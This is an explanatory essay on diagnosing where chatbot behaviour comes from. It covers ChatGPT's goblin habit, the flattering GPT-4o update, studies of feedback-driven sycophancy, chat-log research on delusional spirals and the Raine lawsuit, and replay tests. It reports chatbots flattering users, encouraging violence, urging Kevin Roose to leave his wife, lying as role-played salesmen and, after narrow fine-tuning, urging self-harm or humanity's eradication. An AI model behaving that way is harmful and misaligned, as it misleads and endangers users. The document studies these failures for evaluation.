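OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the versions then in use. The drop confirms that the setting had been producing many of them. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had outside Nerdy. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, so retiring the setting came too late to remove what the model had learned.

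For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered the data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it resorted to an instruction which, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the ban. Users can therefore run the same requests with and without the instruction and compare how often creatures appear, a test the public can rarely run on a company's hidden instructions.

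The account is the most complete public trace of its kind, and it is stronger than xAI's explanation of Grok's hateful posts because it gives figures for several of the causal steps. However, OpenAI does not report training a second model that was identical except for the Nerdy reward, which would be the most direct test. It says only that the evidence, taken together, "suggests" that the habit spread from Nerdy training. One would also expect the two rates to rise in parallel if some other change in training had encouraged goblins everywhere. The reward audit and the examples in the fine-tuning data make that less likely, but neither rules it out.

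ChatGPT was mentioning goblins even to users with no interest in fantasy. A fantasy reader who got a goblin in an answer about tax could easily have assumed it came from ChatGPT's memory of them, just as the kayaker could when an answer mentions a river.

The company in the invented example could trace the violent stories in the same way. It could check whether violence clusters under one setting or one kind of memory, then compare the rewards for violent and peaceful stories written in answer to the same request. The user can't run either check, but they can switch the model's personality, try another version of the model and ask whether other people get the same endings.

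### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's best-known episode of sycophancy also began with a new version. The company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

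Users did not all change in one weekend, so the sudden shift in the model's behaviour points to the update. It does not show which part of the update was responsible, because OpenAI had combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined.

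OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update relied too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The later account specifies that the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

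Adding a signal from users' feedback buttons can make training favour flattery over honesty. Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, the primary reward gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' feedback gives the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If the two scores are added, the flattering answer wins by 15 to 13.

| Weight on primary reward and on user feedback (invented) | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
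|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| 60% and 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

People's opinions of each answer are the same in both rows. Only the weights change, but training would favour honesty under one set and flattery under the other. In this sense, OpenAI decided how much the preference users expressed through the buttons would count.

In May 2025, OpenAI gave memory a smaller part in its explanation, saying that it had seen cases in which user memory made the sycophancy worse but had no evidence that memory broadly increased it. Later experiments by Jain and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues found large increases in sycophancy with memory profiles in several models. OpenAI's statement reflects what it knew then and is weak evidence about assistants with memory in general.

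OpenAI's checks before the launch also show how easily a comparison of versions can miss a tendency that testers haven't chosen to measure. The company's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users.

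### Did users teach the model to flatter?

The GPT-4o episode seems to support a popular explanation of sycophancy, that models learn to flatter because people reward it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined that explanation in two studies accompanying their work on user profiles.

#### What people preferred

One study examined three collections of human judgments that developers can use in training. In HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, paid workers chose the more helpful of two answers. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public voted between answers, usually from different models. In Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four answers. The researchers had a language model grade how far each answer agreed with the user, then checked whether the preferred answer was the one that agreed more.

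| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The gaps are modest, and much of the preference for agreement appears where agreement was appropriate. For accurate factual claims, the gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment, but wanting a correct statement confirmed is not the same as wanting flattery. If people generally rewarded flattery, the gaps should be large, especially where the user was wrong.

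Mistaken claims about morals or personal relationships are an exception to the averages. For these claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Flattery can do harm in advice about a quarrel, so the Chatbot Arena figure is evidence for the popular explanation. The researchers suggest that the setting matters, because a visitor voting for a favourite chatbot may judge differently from an annotator in a project about people's values.

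Repeated optimisation could also amplify a weak preference, as the goblins suggest. The preference for agreement was weak in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, where the more agreeable answer was preferred in about 59% of cases, leaving out ties. Even data that mostly rewards agreement with correct claims could teach a model to agree whether or not a claim is correct. The study can't show whether this happens, because the researchers examined the judgments without training a model on them.

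#### What the graders preferred

Developers also use language models to score answers during training, usually against a written list of criteria called a rubric. The researchers' other study tested whether rubrics can produce sycophancy without human votes. The researchers chose 20 values likely to do so, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write a rubric for each. Their instructions never mentioned sycophancy, but the supportiveness rubric marked answers down for challenging the user, and the social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

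For every value there was an opposing rubric that rewarded its conceptual opposite. The researchers trained a separate copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with each of the 40 rubrics, on requests taken from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. At each step the model wrote a group of answers to one request, the grader gave each answer a reward *r*, and the training calculated

*A* = (*r* − *μ*) / (*σ* + *ε*)

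Here *μ* is the average reward in the group, *σ* is the spread of the rewards, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training made answers with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. Because *A* depends only on how an answer compares with the others in its group, a grader that regularly gives slightly higher rewards to more agreeable answers pushes the model toward them each time.

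After 1,000 steps, the models trained on rubrics that stressed these values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of cases on average, compared with 36.93% for those trained on the opposing rubrics, a difference of 2.95 points. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. It grew throughout training, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500, and showed no sign of levelling off.

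The effect is consistent but small. A copy trained with a neutral grader agreed inappropriately in 37.89% of cases, so stressing the chosen values added only about 2 points, and the opposing rubrics account for the remaining point of the difference. Most of this model's inappropriate agreement must have had some other source. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. The experiment therefore shows one way sycophancy can arise, but it used a single small model and hand-picked values, so we can't infer from it how much of the flattery in commercial chatbots arose this way.

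The claim that users taught the model to flatter needs qualifying. Users didn't vote on the supportiveness rubric. The developers chose supportiveness as a value, one language model wrote the rubric, and another applied it. Users' votes do seem to have mattered for GPT-4o, but OpenAI decided to turn them into a reward and chose how much weight to give it. Where human feedback pushed a model towards flattery, most of that feedback came from people other than the one now reading the answer, so someone who has never clicked thumbs-up can get the same flattery as someone who clicks it every day.

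## Finding who led in a long conversation

Most of the tests so far use a fresh chat with one request and one answer. A long conversation is harder to analyse because each side's words become part of the other's input. The user's next message depends on everything they have read so far and on their life outside the chat, which the log does not record. The model also continues its own earlier text, so a theme can persist even if the user ignores it.

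A tester can look for evidence of who led in the log by checking who mentioned a theme first, who made it more intense, and how often each side follows the other compared with its ordinary rate. The tester can also replay the conversation from a chosen turn with one message changed. Replay takes more work, but it is the only one of the four measures that tests a cause directly.

### Who mentioned it first

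An early case shows why the question of who led needs a separate answer for each theme. In February 2023, Kevin Roose of the New York Times spent about two hours talking to Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney. Roose brought up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", and the chatbot responded with destructive fantasies. Later it declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Roose had suggested neither idea and tried to change the subject, so he led on the first theme and the chatbot led on the second.

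In the invented example, the tester finds 20 logged evenings with violence. The assistant introduced the violence on 17 of them, and the user did on the other three, for instance by asking whether a missing character was dead. The 95% Wilson interval for the assistant's share is 64% to 95%, so the assistant probably introduces the violence on most such evenings.

The user's memory can still be a cause when the assistant is the first to mention violence. The visible log begins with the user's request, but the model's input begins earlier, with the system prompt and the memory, so the model had the podcast line before anyone mentioned violence. The deletion test confirms that the line had an effect. Every run used the same plain request, so the assistant introduced the violence in all 41 violent stories written with the user's memory, but removing the podcast line cut the number to 12.

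A count of 17 out of 20 also doesn't show that the model is unusually ready to introduce violence, because the assistant writes nearly all the text. Suppose it wrote 95% of the words on these evenings (also an invented figure). If the first mention of violence were equally likely to fall on any word, it would come from the assistant on 19 evenings out of 20. The tester should also read the peaceful evenings, since the user may have mentioned violence on some of them without the assistant taking it up.

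An exported log can give a wrong impression of who led. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, explain that ChatGPT exports a conversation as a branching tree. Asking for a new response or editing a message creates a new branch, and an analyst has to choose which one to read. If a user kept regenerating a gentle story until one included a murder, the final branch would show only a plain request and the story with the murder. The export also includes messages marked as hidden from the conversation, which can influence the visible reply.

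### Counting mentions in the Raine case

A separate measure is how often each side mentions a theme. Matthew and Maria Raine cited such counts when they sued OpenAI in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. According to their complaint, as quoted by Tech Policy Press, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, about six times as often. The family calls his death the predictable result of deliberate design choices, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

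OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), it replied that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* adds that OpenAI objects that the complaint uses selected portions of the chats, and that the logs cited in OpenAI's reply are under seal. Outsiders therefore can't check either side's counts.

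The sixfold difference needs to be corrected for length. PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny* describes an exchange in which Adam called ChatGPT his only friend. The part of his message that PolitiFact quotes has 32 words, and the reply had 384, or 12 times as many. If that ratio held throughout, ChatGPT would have mentioned suicide about half as often per word as Adam did. One exchange is far too little to establish the ratio, but it shows that correcting for length could reverse the comparison. The remedy is to report mentions per 1,000 words and the share of each side's messages that contain a mention.

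The analysis should not remove the effect of length entirely, though, because a person in distress reads the whole reply and the company's choices affect how long replies are. The rate per word is a better measure of how strongly each side tends towards the theme, but the raw count better reflects how much of it the user was exposed to.

Safety messages need a different correction, because a reply that offers a crisis line may well contain the word "suicide". According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), OpenAI counted directions to crisis resources and to trusted individuals, and a reply urging someone to talk to a relative may not mention suicide. If there were 100 safety messages, they would have to contain 1,062 mentions, or more than ten each, to account for the whole difference between ChatGPT's total and Adam's. Safety messages are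 therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference, though they could explain some of it.

These messages should stay in the analysis because they are evidence of what the system did. A grader can sort each mention into encouragement, discouragement or neither, and report the three separately. A harmful reply still matters even among a hundred good ones, and a high total of mentions does not show that any were harmful.

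Even corrected counts would not settle the dispute, because ChatGPT could have made matters worse even if Adam raised the subject of suicide first. OpenAI stresses in its reply where Adam's suicidal thoughts began, while his family stresses in their complaint what ChatGPT did after he expressed them.

Another lawsuit concerns the direction of a conversation more than the number of mentions. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports the family's allegation that, over three months, ChatGPT steered their son from the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius towards Nietzsche and nihilism. Investigators could check a log to see who first named Nietzsche, but they would need a baseline rate to tell whether ChatGPT brings him up with most people who ask about Stoicism.

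### Who made it more intense

One side may introduce a theme and the other escalate it. To measure escalation, the tester scores every message on a fixed scale and notes each message that scores higher than all earlier ones. The invented conversation below uses 0 for no violence, 1 for a threat, 2 for an injury and 3 for a death.

| Message | Content | Score | New high |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Asks for a short story | 0 | |
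| Assistant | A lighthouse keeper receives a threatening letter | 1 | Yes |
| User | "Go on" | 0 | |
| Assistant | A second threatening letter arrives | 1 | |
| User | Asks whether the writer of the letters hurts him | 2 | Yes |
| Assistant | The keeper dies | 3 | Yes |

The assistant introduced the theme and raised its intensity twice. The user raised it once, with a question that might have come from curiosity or from worry about the keeper. "Go on" scores zero, although it let the story continue in the same direction. The tester should therefore count the steps and also read the messages around each one. Nor can the tester tell from a rising score what, if anything, the model is aiming at.

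*AI Psychosis* (2026) finds that extended conversations with AI can amplify language related to delusions, and that giving the AI a score for such language at each turn can reduce or reverse the effect. This is better evidence of the AI's contribution than a rising score alone, because giving the AI the score changed the conversation's course, but it does not show that the AI started the delusional talk.

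### Nineteen people's chat logs

In the largest close study of harmful long conversations, Moore and colleagues collected 391,562 messages, in 4,761 conversations, from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. Many came through a support group, and some had appeared in news stories. The researchers read samples of the logs and developed 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a user expressing romantic interest or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. A Gemini model then applied the codes, reading each message with the three before it.

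The grader agreed moderately with human raters. On a sample of 560 items, Cohen's kappa between the grader and the majority of three human raters was 0.566, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement among the humans was 0.613 on a similar scale. Most of the grader's mistakes were false alarms. The human raters confirmed 183 of the 299 items it marked, and it missed eight that they would have marked.

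Markers of sycophancy appeared in more than 80% of chatbot messages according to the paper's introduction, or more than 70% according to its chart, which averages over participants. This broad category includes restating what the user said, which is closer to mirroring in the sense used here, and positive affirmation, which may sometimes be deserved. It also includes more serious behaviour, such as telling users that their ideas have historic or cosmic importance. However, human raters confirmed only 4 of the 13 sampled messages that the grader had marked for this behaviour.

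The most alarming result concerns users who voiced violent thoughts about other people. The grader found 133 such messages, and two researchers read them and confirmed 82. The chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence within the next three messages in 33.3% of the confirmed cases (about 27) and discouraged it in 16.7%. One passage in the paper gives 17% for encouragement, but this is probably a slip, since 17% is the rounded figure for discouragement and Moore and colleagues repeat the 33.3% in their summary.

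The one-third figure is much less certain than it sounds. Only two of the 19 people sent five or more of the violent messages, so the 82 cases mostly reflect a few people's conversations. The researchers checked all the user messages by hand, but not all the chatbot's replies. In the validation sample, human raters confirmed only three of the ten replies the grader had marked as facilitating violence, so the true share could be well below a third. Still, some replies were clearly dangerous. When one user threatened to kill people at an AI company, the chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect his AI girlfriend, then described him taking revenge with her beside him.

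#### What follows what

The study also compares what happens after a given kind of message with the ordinary rate. If a code appears in a share *p* of messages, the chance of seeing it at least once in three messages is

1 − (1 − *p*)³

provided the messages are independent. The researchers compare this with how often the code actually appears in the three messages after, say, a user's declaration of love. They report that the chatbot is then 7.4 times "more likely" to express romantic interest itself. This is a ratio of odds, so it overstates the change in probability. Chatbots expressed romantic interest in roughly 22% of their messages, which gives an ordinary three-message rate of about 52%. Multiplying the odds by 7.4 raises that to about 89%.

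The increase is large, but it does not show that the user led, because romantic messages come in clusters. During an hour of romantic role-play, a romantic message from either side will usually be followed by another, no matter who started the role-play or who is keeping it going. The ratio could also be high in the other direction, from chatbot to user. It would be fairer to take the ordinary rate from similar stretches of conversation in which the other side had not just mentioned the theme.

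The researchers also didn't apply the 28 codes to a comparison group of equally heavy users who came to no harm, so the study can't show whether sycophancy was more common in the harmful conversations than in ordinary ones. They left out logs that did not appear to show delusions, so how common delusional talk was in the remaining logs doesn't show how common it is among chatbot users.

### Estimating influence in both directions

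Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, went further with logs from the same project. Their statistical model predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion from all the delusional messages before it. For a chatbot's message, in simplified form,

log-odds = *α* + *β*₁*z*₁ + *β*₂*z*₂

Here *α* is the starting level, *z*₁ is the accumulated influence of the user's delusional messages, and *z*₂ is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's own. Each *z* rises after a delusional message and then decays, and each *β* sets how strong that influence is. A matching equation predicts the user's messages.

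| Influence | Initial strength (*β*) | Half-life, in turns | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The average influence is measured in log-odds, so 1.09 means that the chatbot's own earlier messages roughly tripled the odds of another delusional one. The user's effect on the chatbot was the strongest at first, but it faded within a turn or two and had the lowest average. A user's delusional message could prompt the chatbot to write one too, but the chatbot continued mainly because of what it had already written. This complicates the usual explanation that the chatbot just keeps agreeing with the user.

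The researchers also fitted a version without any influence from chatbot to user, and it predicted the messages much less well. Knowing what the chatbot had written helped to predict the user's next messages, even after accounting for what the user had written before. This relationship, known as Granger causality, is stronger evidence than finding that two things occur together, but it is still evidence about timing. Something outside the chat could lead a user to ask about a conspiracy and, an hour later, to believe in it. The chatbot's answers in between could then help to predict the belief without having caused it.

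Memory could produce a similar illusion. If a stored note about the user's "discovery" is in the chatbot's input throughout a conversation, it could make delusional replies more likely at every turn. The statistical model includes no information about memory, so its estimate of the chatbot's influence on itself might include the note's lasting effect. The model accounts for lasting differences between people, but not for a note that appears halfway through one person's history.

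The labels are imperfect too. A majority of three human raters disagreed with about a third of the grader's "delusional" labels on user messages. The grader's input also included the three preceding messages, so a delusional message may have made it more likely to mark the next one as delusional, which would exaggerate the estimated influence between them. The ranking of the four influences is the best available estimate for these 19 people, but it does not measure how chatbots affect users in general.

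### How agreement can produce a false belief

It is tempting to think that a user who ends up believing something absurd must have been unreasonable from the start. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested that idea with a mathematical model. Their simulated user updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. The user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one, and each round of conversation has four steps:

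1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random according to how strongly the user believes each claim. Someone who is 60% sure of the false claim states it 60% of the time.
2. The bot looks at two facts. Each has a three-in-five chance of supporting the true claim and a two-in-five chance of supporting the false one.
3. The bot reports one fact. An impartial bot picks at random and reports it correctly. A sycophantic bot reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, and makes it up if necessary.
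4. The user updates their belief, assuming that the bot is impartial.

Each reported fact multiplies the odds of the claim it supports by 1.5 (3/5 ÷ 2/5). If the user happens to state the false claim first and the bot supports it, the user's belief in it rises from 50% to 60%. The user is then more likely to repeat it, and the bot to support it again. Once the user has heard 12 more facts for the false claim than for the true one, the odds favour the false claim by about 130 to 1, and the user is more than 99% sure of it.

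The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Users almost never became 99% sure of the false claim with an impartial bot, but half did with a bot that was sycophantic in every round. Even a bot that was sycophantic in a tenth of rounds produced significantly more false certainty than an impartial one. A bot that made up facts at random, without regard to the user's opinion, did less damage than the sycophantic bot at every level, so made-up facts alone do not explain the result.

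Requiring the bot to tell the truth helped but did not solve the problem, because the bot could still choose which true fact to report. When the user states the false claim, the bot can report a fact that supports it if at least one of the two facts does, which has a probability of 1 − (3/5)², or 64%. An impartial bot would report such a fact only 40% of the time. When the user states the true claim, the bot reports a fact supporting the false one only if both facts do, which has a probability of 16%. A user who is 60% sure of the false claim therefore hears a true fact that supports it in about 45% of rounds, and one who is 90% sure hears one in about 59%.

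Warning the user also helped only partly. In another version, the user knew that the bot might be sycophantic and tried to work out how often it was. False certainty became much rarer, but it was still more common than with an impartial bot when the sycophancy rate was between 10% and 50%. Above 50%, the user could usually detect the flattery and discount it. Flattery was harder to detect when the bot was also truthful, and warned users were more vulnerable to a truthful bot than to one that made things up.

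The simulation shows how checking who raised a claim first can identify the wrong cause. The bot has no opinion of its own, and the user's early statements largely determine which claim it ends up supporting. In a log, the user would state the false belief and the bot would only agree, yet the same user would almost never have become certain with an impartial bot. As in the earlier Hegel example, the user sets the direction of the lean and the model sets its size, but here the user's opinion also grows stronger with each round.

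The result proves that such a spiral is possible, but not that it is common. The simulated user learns about the claim only from the bot, whereas real people can ask a friend or read a newspaper. The simulated user also updates its beliefs by exact rules, which real people don't do. And because the bot answers with one fact per round, the simulation leaves out the long, self-continuing replies that mattered most in Mehta and colleagues' logs.

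### Replaying the conversation

Replay can test whether a particular message mattered. The tester chooses a turn, restores everything the model had received up to that point, and samples many continuations. Then the tester replaces one message with a neutral one of similar length and samples again. The difference in how often the two sets of continuations contain violence is an estimate of the message's effect.

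For the nightly stories, suppose the tester restarts the conversation from one long evening just before the assistant's sixth reply and samples 100 replies under each condition. All the figures are invented.

| Change before the sixth reply | Violent replies out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 62 |
| Replace the user's last message with "Please go on" | 57 |
| Replace the assistant's fifth reply with a calm passage | 21 |
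| Remove the podcast line from the memory | 50 |

Replacing the assistant's own previous reply lowers the rate by 41 points, with a plausible range of about 28 to 52. The other two differences could be due to chance. At this point in the conversation, the model is mainly continuing what it has already written, and the user's last message contributes little.

The last row leaves out any effect the podcast line had on earlier replies, so the tester has to restart from the first turn to measure its effect on the whole evening. The user's recorded messages may then no longer fit the new stories. For example, "Does he ever leave the lighthouse?" makes no sense if the new story is about a bakery. The tester can either use only messages that fit any story, such as "Go on", or have another language model play the user, though the result would then also depend on how that model tends to write.

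OpenAI says it is using new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. Mehta and colleagues recommend replaying real conversations or training simulated users on them. They also suggest testing whether a chatbot can recover after writing something harmful. In a replay, the tester would leave the harmful reply in place and count how often the model recovers.

Replay works much better for the model than for the person, because a tester can give a model the same conversation hundreds of times, but a person can't forget having read it. Mehta and colleagues also point out that it would be unethical to manipulate a chatbot to see whether it drives people into delusion. Evidence of the chatbot's effect on the user will therefore have to come mostly from timing, simulations and safer experiments. For the nightly stories, for example, the user could agree to receive a calm or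 violent opening each evening, chosen at random, and the tester could count how often the user's replies turn violent.

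## Telling mirroring, sycophancy and misalignment apart in violent content

The violence in the invented example comes partly from the podcast line, partly from how this model uses it and, on long evenings, partly from the model's own earlier text. The user still doesn't know whether the violence is mirroring, sycophancy or misalignment in the narrow sense. To tell them apart, the tester has to change the user's tastes, the user's reactions or the task, and compare the results with what each explanation predicts.

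The comparison should also include more mundane explanations. The model may be following genre conventions, since a story that opens with a detective usually introduces a dead body early on. It may be using one memory entry where it isn't relevant, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when it used crime statistics to explain GDP to a retired police officer. Or training may have left the model with a habit that appears regardless of who is asking, as with ChatGPT's references to goblins.

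### Six explanations and their predictions

| Explanation | The memory also says "I prefer gentle stories" | The user objects, or asks for criticism | The task has nothing to do with stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | The stories turn gentle | The stories follow any new theme or tone; a request for criticism changes little | The user's interests and tone turn up, without hostility |
| Sycophancy | The stories turn gentle if the user seems to want that | Violence stops after an objection; agreement weakens when the user asks for criticism | The model agrees too readily with the user's opinions |
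| Misalignment | Violence continues, perhaps in disguise | Violence continues | Some answers are hostile or harmful |
| Genre conventions | Violence falls if "gentle" changes the genre | Violence falls if the user asks for another genre | No effect |
| Over-used memory entry | Violence falls if the new entry outweighs the podcasts | Violence falls if the user tells the model to ignore the podcasts | Crime or podcasts turn up where they don't belong, without hostility |
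| Habit left by training | Little change, unless an explicit instruction overrides the habit | Little change | Depends on the habit, but other users get the same |

With the gentle preference alone, a fall in violence is evidence mainly against misalignment and a persistent habit, because mirroring, sycophancy, genre and over-use could all produce it.

Over-use is hard to tell from mirroring because it is a lopsided form of mirroring. A model that mirrors the user in general should draw on their gardening and grandchildren about as readily as their podcasts. If its stories nearly always draw on the podcasts rather than anything else in the memory, over-use is the better description.

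Sycophancy is easier to test by asking the model to evaluate a story than by asking it to write one, because a story can properly be written to please the user but an evaluation should not be. The tester could take a violent story with an obvious flaw, such as a killer who is in two places at once, and ask the model to evaluate it in two separate chats. In the first chat the user calls the story their favourite, and in the second they call it a disappointment. A sycophantic model would pass over the flaw in the first chat and dwell on it in the second. The tester then repeats both chats with the sentence "Please disagree with me if you think I'm wrong". If the two evaluations move closer together, at least part of the gap came from agreement with the user. The tester can also learn something by disputing each evaluation, since Du and colleagues note that language models often abandon their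 first position when the user presses them.

This would show that the model flatters people about stories, but not that flattery caused the killings in them. To test that, the tester could reply "Lovely, thank you" only after violent stories in one set of chats and only after gentle stories in another. The reply contains no theme, so it gives the model nothing new to mirror. If violence grew only in the chats where the tester thanked the model for violent stories, approval would be part of the cause.

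A user's objection to violence is more informative if the model ignores it. If killings kept appearing after the user had plainly asked for none, mirroring and sycophancy would be poor explanations, though a training habit or the model's own earlier text might still be the cause. If the killings stopped, misalignment would be less likely but still possible, because a model could comply with that request and behave badly elsewhere.

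Tests on unrelated tasks can also miss narrow misalignment, which can arise even from well-behaved training examples. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), researchers fine-tuned four models on such examples and found more misaligned answers in the matching test domain, in all three pairs of domains they tried. With few exceptions, the models' behaviour elsewhere did not get noticeably worse.

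### From sinister output to sinister aims

People who suspect misalignment rarely run such tests. They argue from the output itself, roughly like this:

1. The stories are sinister.
2. The user did not ask for that, so it came from the model.
3. It keeps happening, so the model is disposed to produce it.
4. The best explanation for such a disposition is an aim that the sinister content serves.
5. A model with that aim will pursue it in other tasks as well.

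Whether the stories are sinister depends on what we mean by the word. A murder in a detective story is part of the plot, and it would be more worrying if the text threatened the reader or the model recommended violence to someone who wanted advice. The tester's rule for violent stories counts only what happens to the characters, so it can't detect such threats or recommendations. Graders should record depictions, threats and recommendations separately.

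The deletion test showed that the killings didn't come from the model alone, although the user didn't ask for them. The repetition shows a disposition that depends heavily on the memory.

The inference from a disposition to an aim is the weakest step. OpenAI could explain ChatGPT's goblins, for example, without assuming that the model had any purpose for them. Unlike a tendency, an aim implies that the model would reach the same result by other means if the usual way were blocked. If the user ruled out killings, a model that aimed to disturb them would try something else, perhaps a lost child or a dying pet. There would be no reason to expect this from a model that was merely reusing a note about podcasts.

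Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* that researchers can read too much into model behaviour when they study deception, emergent misalignment and sycophancy. They blame unclear concepts, fragile datasets, experimental design and a shortage of tests that intervene on the supposed cause. A user's own collection of stories that frightened them is weaker evidence than any of those studies.

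The claim about other tasks is the most useful part of the argument because a tester can check it. If the model also gives hostile answers to unrelated questions, such as ones about bicycles or rent, the violent stories start to look like part of a broader misalignment. Without such answers, the argument loses its main support.

### Roles and reflections

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains sinister output without assuming that the model has any aim. It argues that a chatbot continues a dialogue as the character it has been playing would. The company's hidden instructions describe a friendly assistant, but the description is necessarily brief, and the conversation can extend or override it. The novels and screenplays in the training text contain many rejected lovers and many machines that attack people to protect themselves, so a conversation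 that resembles either situation can bring out the matching character. This would explain why Bing's chatbot declared its love for Kevin Roose.

Unlike an actor, who knows the part in advance, a model usually commits to nothing beforehand. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that has supposedly thought of an object answers yes or no until the player gives up, then names an object that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits, so it can't have chosen one at the start. A tester can do the same with a mystery story by stopping before the ending and regenerating it. If the murderer is the gardener in one version and the sister in the next, the earlier scenes were not leading up to a planned crime. Some current models write hidden notes before they answer, which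 might name the murderer, so the tester should regenerate the notes as well.

Deception needs a different test, because a deceptive character might give the same answer every time. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot prompted to sell cars for more than they are worth. One buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. The chatbot has to lie to them about different things, so a person who plays both buyers can catch it.

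The tester could run a similar test on the nightly stories by adding "is afraid of dogs" to one copy of the memory and "loves dogs" to another. If the model were mirroring the memory, both sets of stories would contain dogs. If the stories were meant to disturb the reader, the dogs would be menacing in the first set, and the second set would be frightening in some other way. Menacing dogs in the first set would not be enough to prove that intent, since any suspense writer might use a reader's fear.

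Shanahan and colleagues concentrate on base models, which have been through pretraining but not reinforcement learning, and say it is unclear how later training affects the role-play view. All commercial chatbots have had some later training. The view is also so flexible that almost any evidence of an aim could be redescribed as evidence of a character with that aim, so it is more useful to ask how stable the character is. A murderous character that appears only in crime stories is less worrying than one that also appears in tax advice. Calling something role-play doesn't make it safe either. As Shanahan and colleagues point out, someone who has sent real money to a real bank account will find little comfort in learning that the chatbot was only playing a swindler.

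Sejnowski (2022) gives the user a bigger role in *Large Language Models and the Reverse Turing Test*. In the original Turing test, a person tries to tell whether they are talking to a machine. According to UC San Diego Today's *AI Chatbot ChatGPT Mirrors Its Users to Appear Intelligent*, Sejnowski, a neuroscientist, reversed the test so that the chatbot assesses how well the interviewer shows human intelligence. He said talking to ChatGPT felt like talking to another neuroscientist. *Survey of Consciousness Theory from Computational Perspective* (2023) calls this the mirror hypothesis and adds that a language model might be used to assess its user's intelligence or personality. Many people who joined the January 2026 picture trend made the same assumption.

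Reflection probably explains why a neuroscientist gets neuroscience back. If it were the whole explanation, different models would reflect the same person in the same way, but the second model in the example wrote far fewer violent stories with the same memory. Sejnowski also compares chatbots to the Mirror of Erised in the Harry Potter books, which shows people what they most desire. This comparison is too strong for the nightly stories, because the model had only a note about podcasts to reflect.

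### When narrow training has broad effects

Research on emergent misalignment provides the strongest evidence that dark output can be a sign of something broader. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on the narrow task of answering ordinary programming requests with code that contained security holes. The model then sometimes gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions answers that told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, or advocated eradicating humanity. A version of Betley's study appeared in *Nature* in January 2026.

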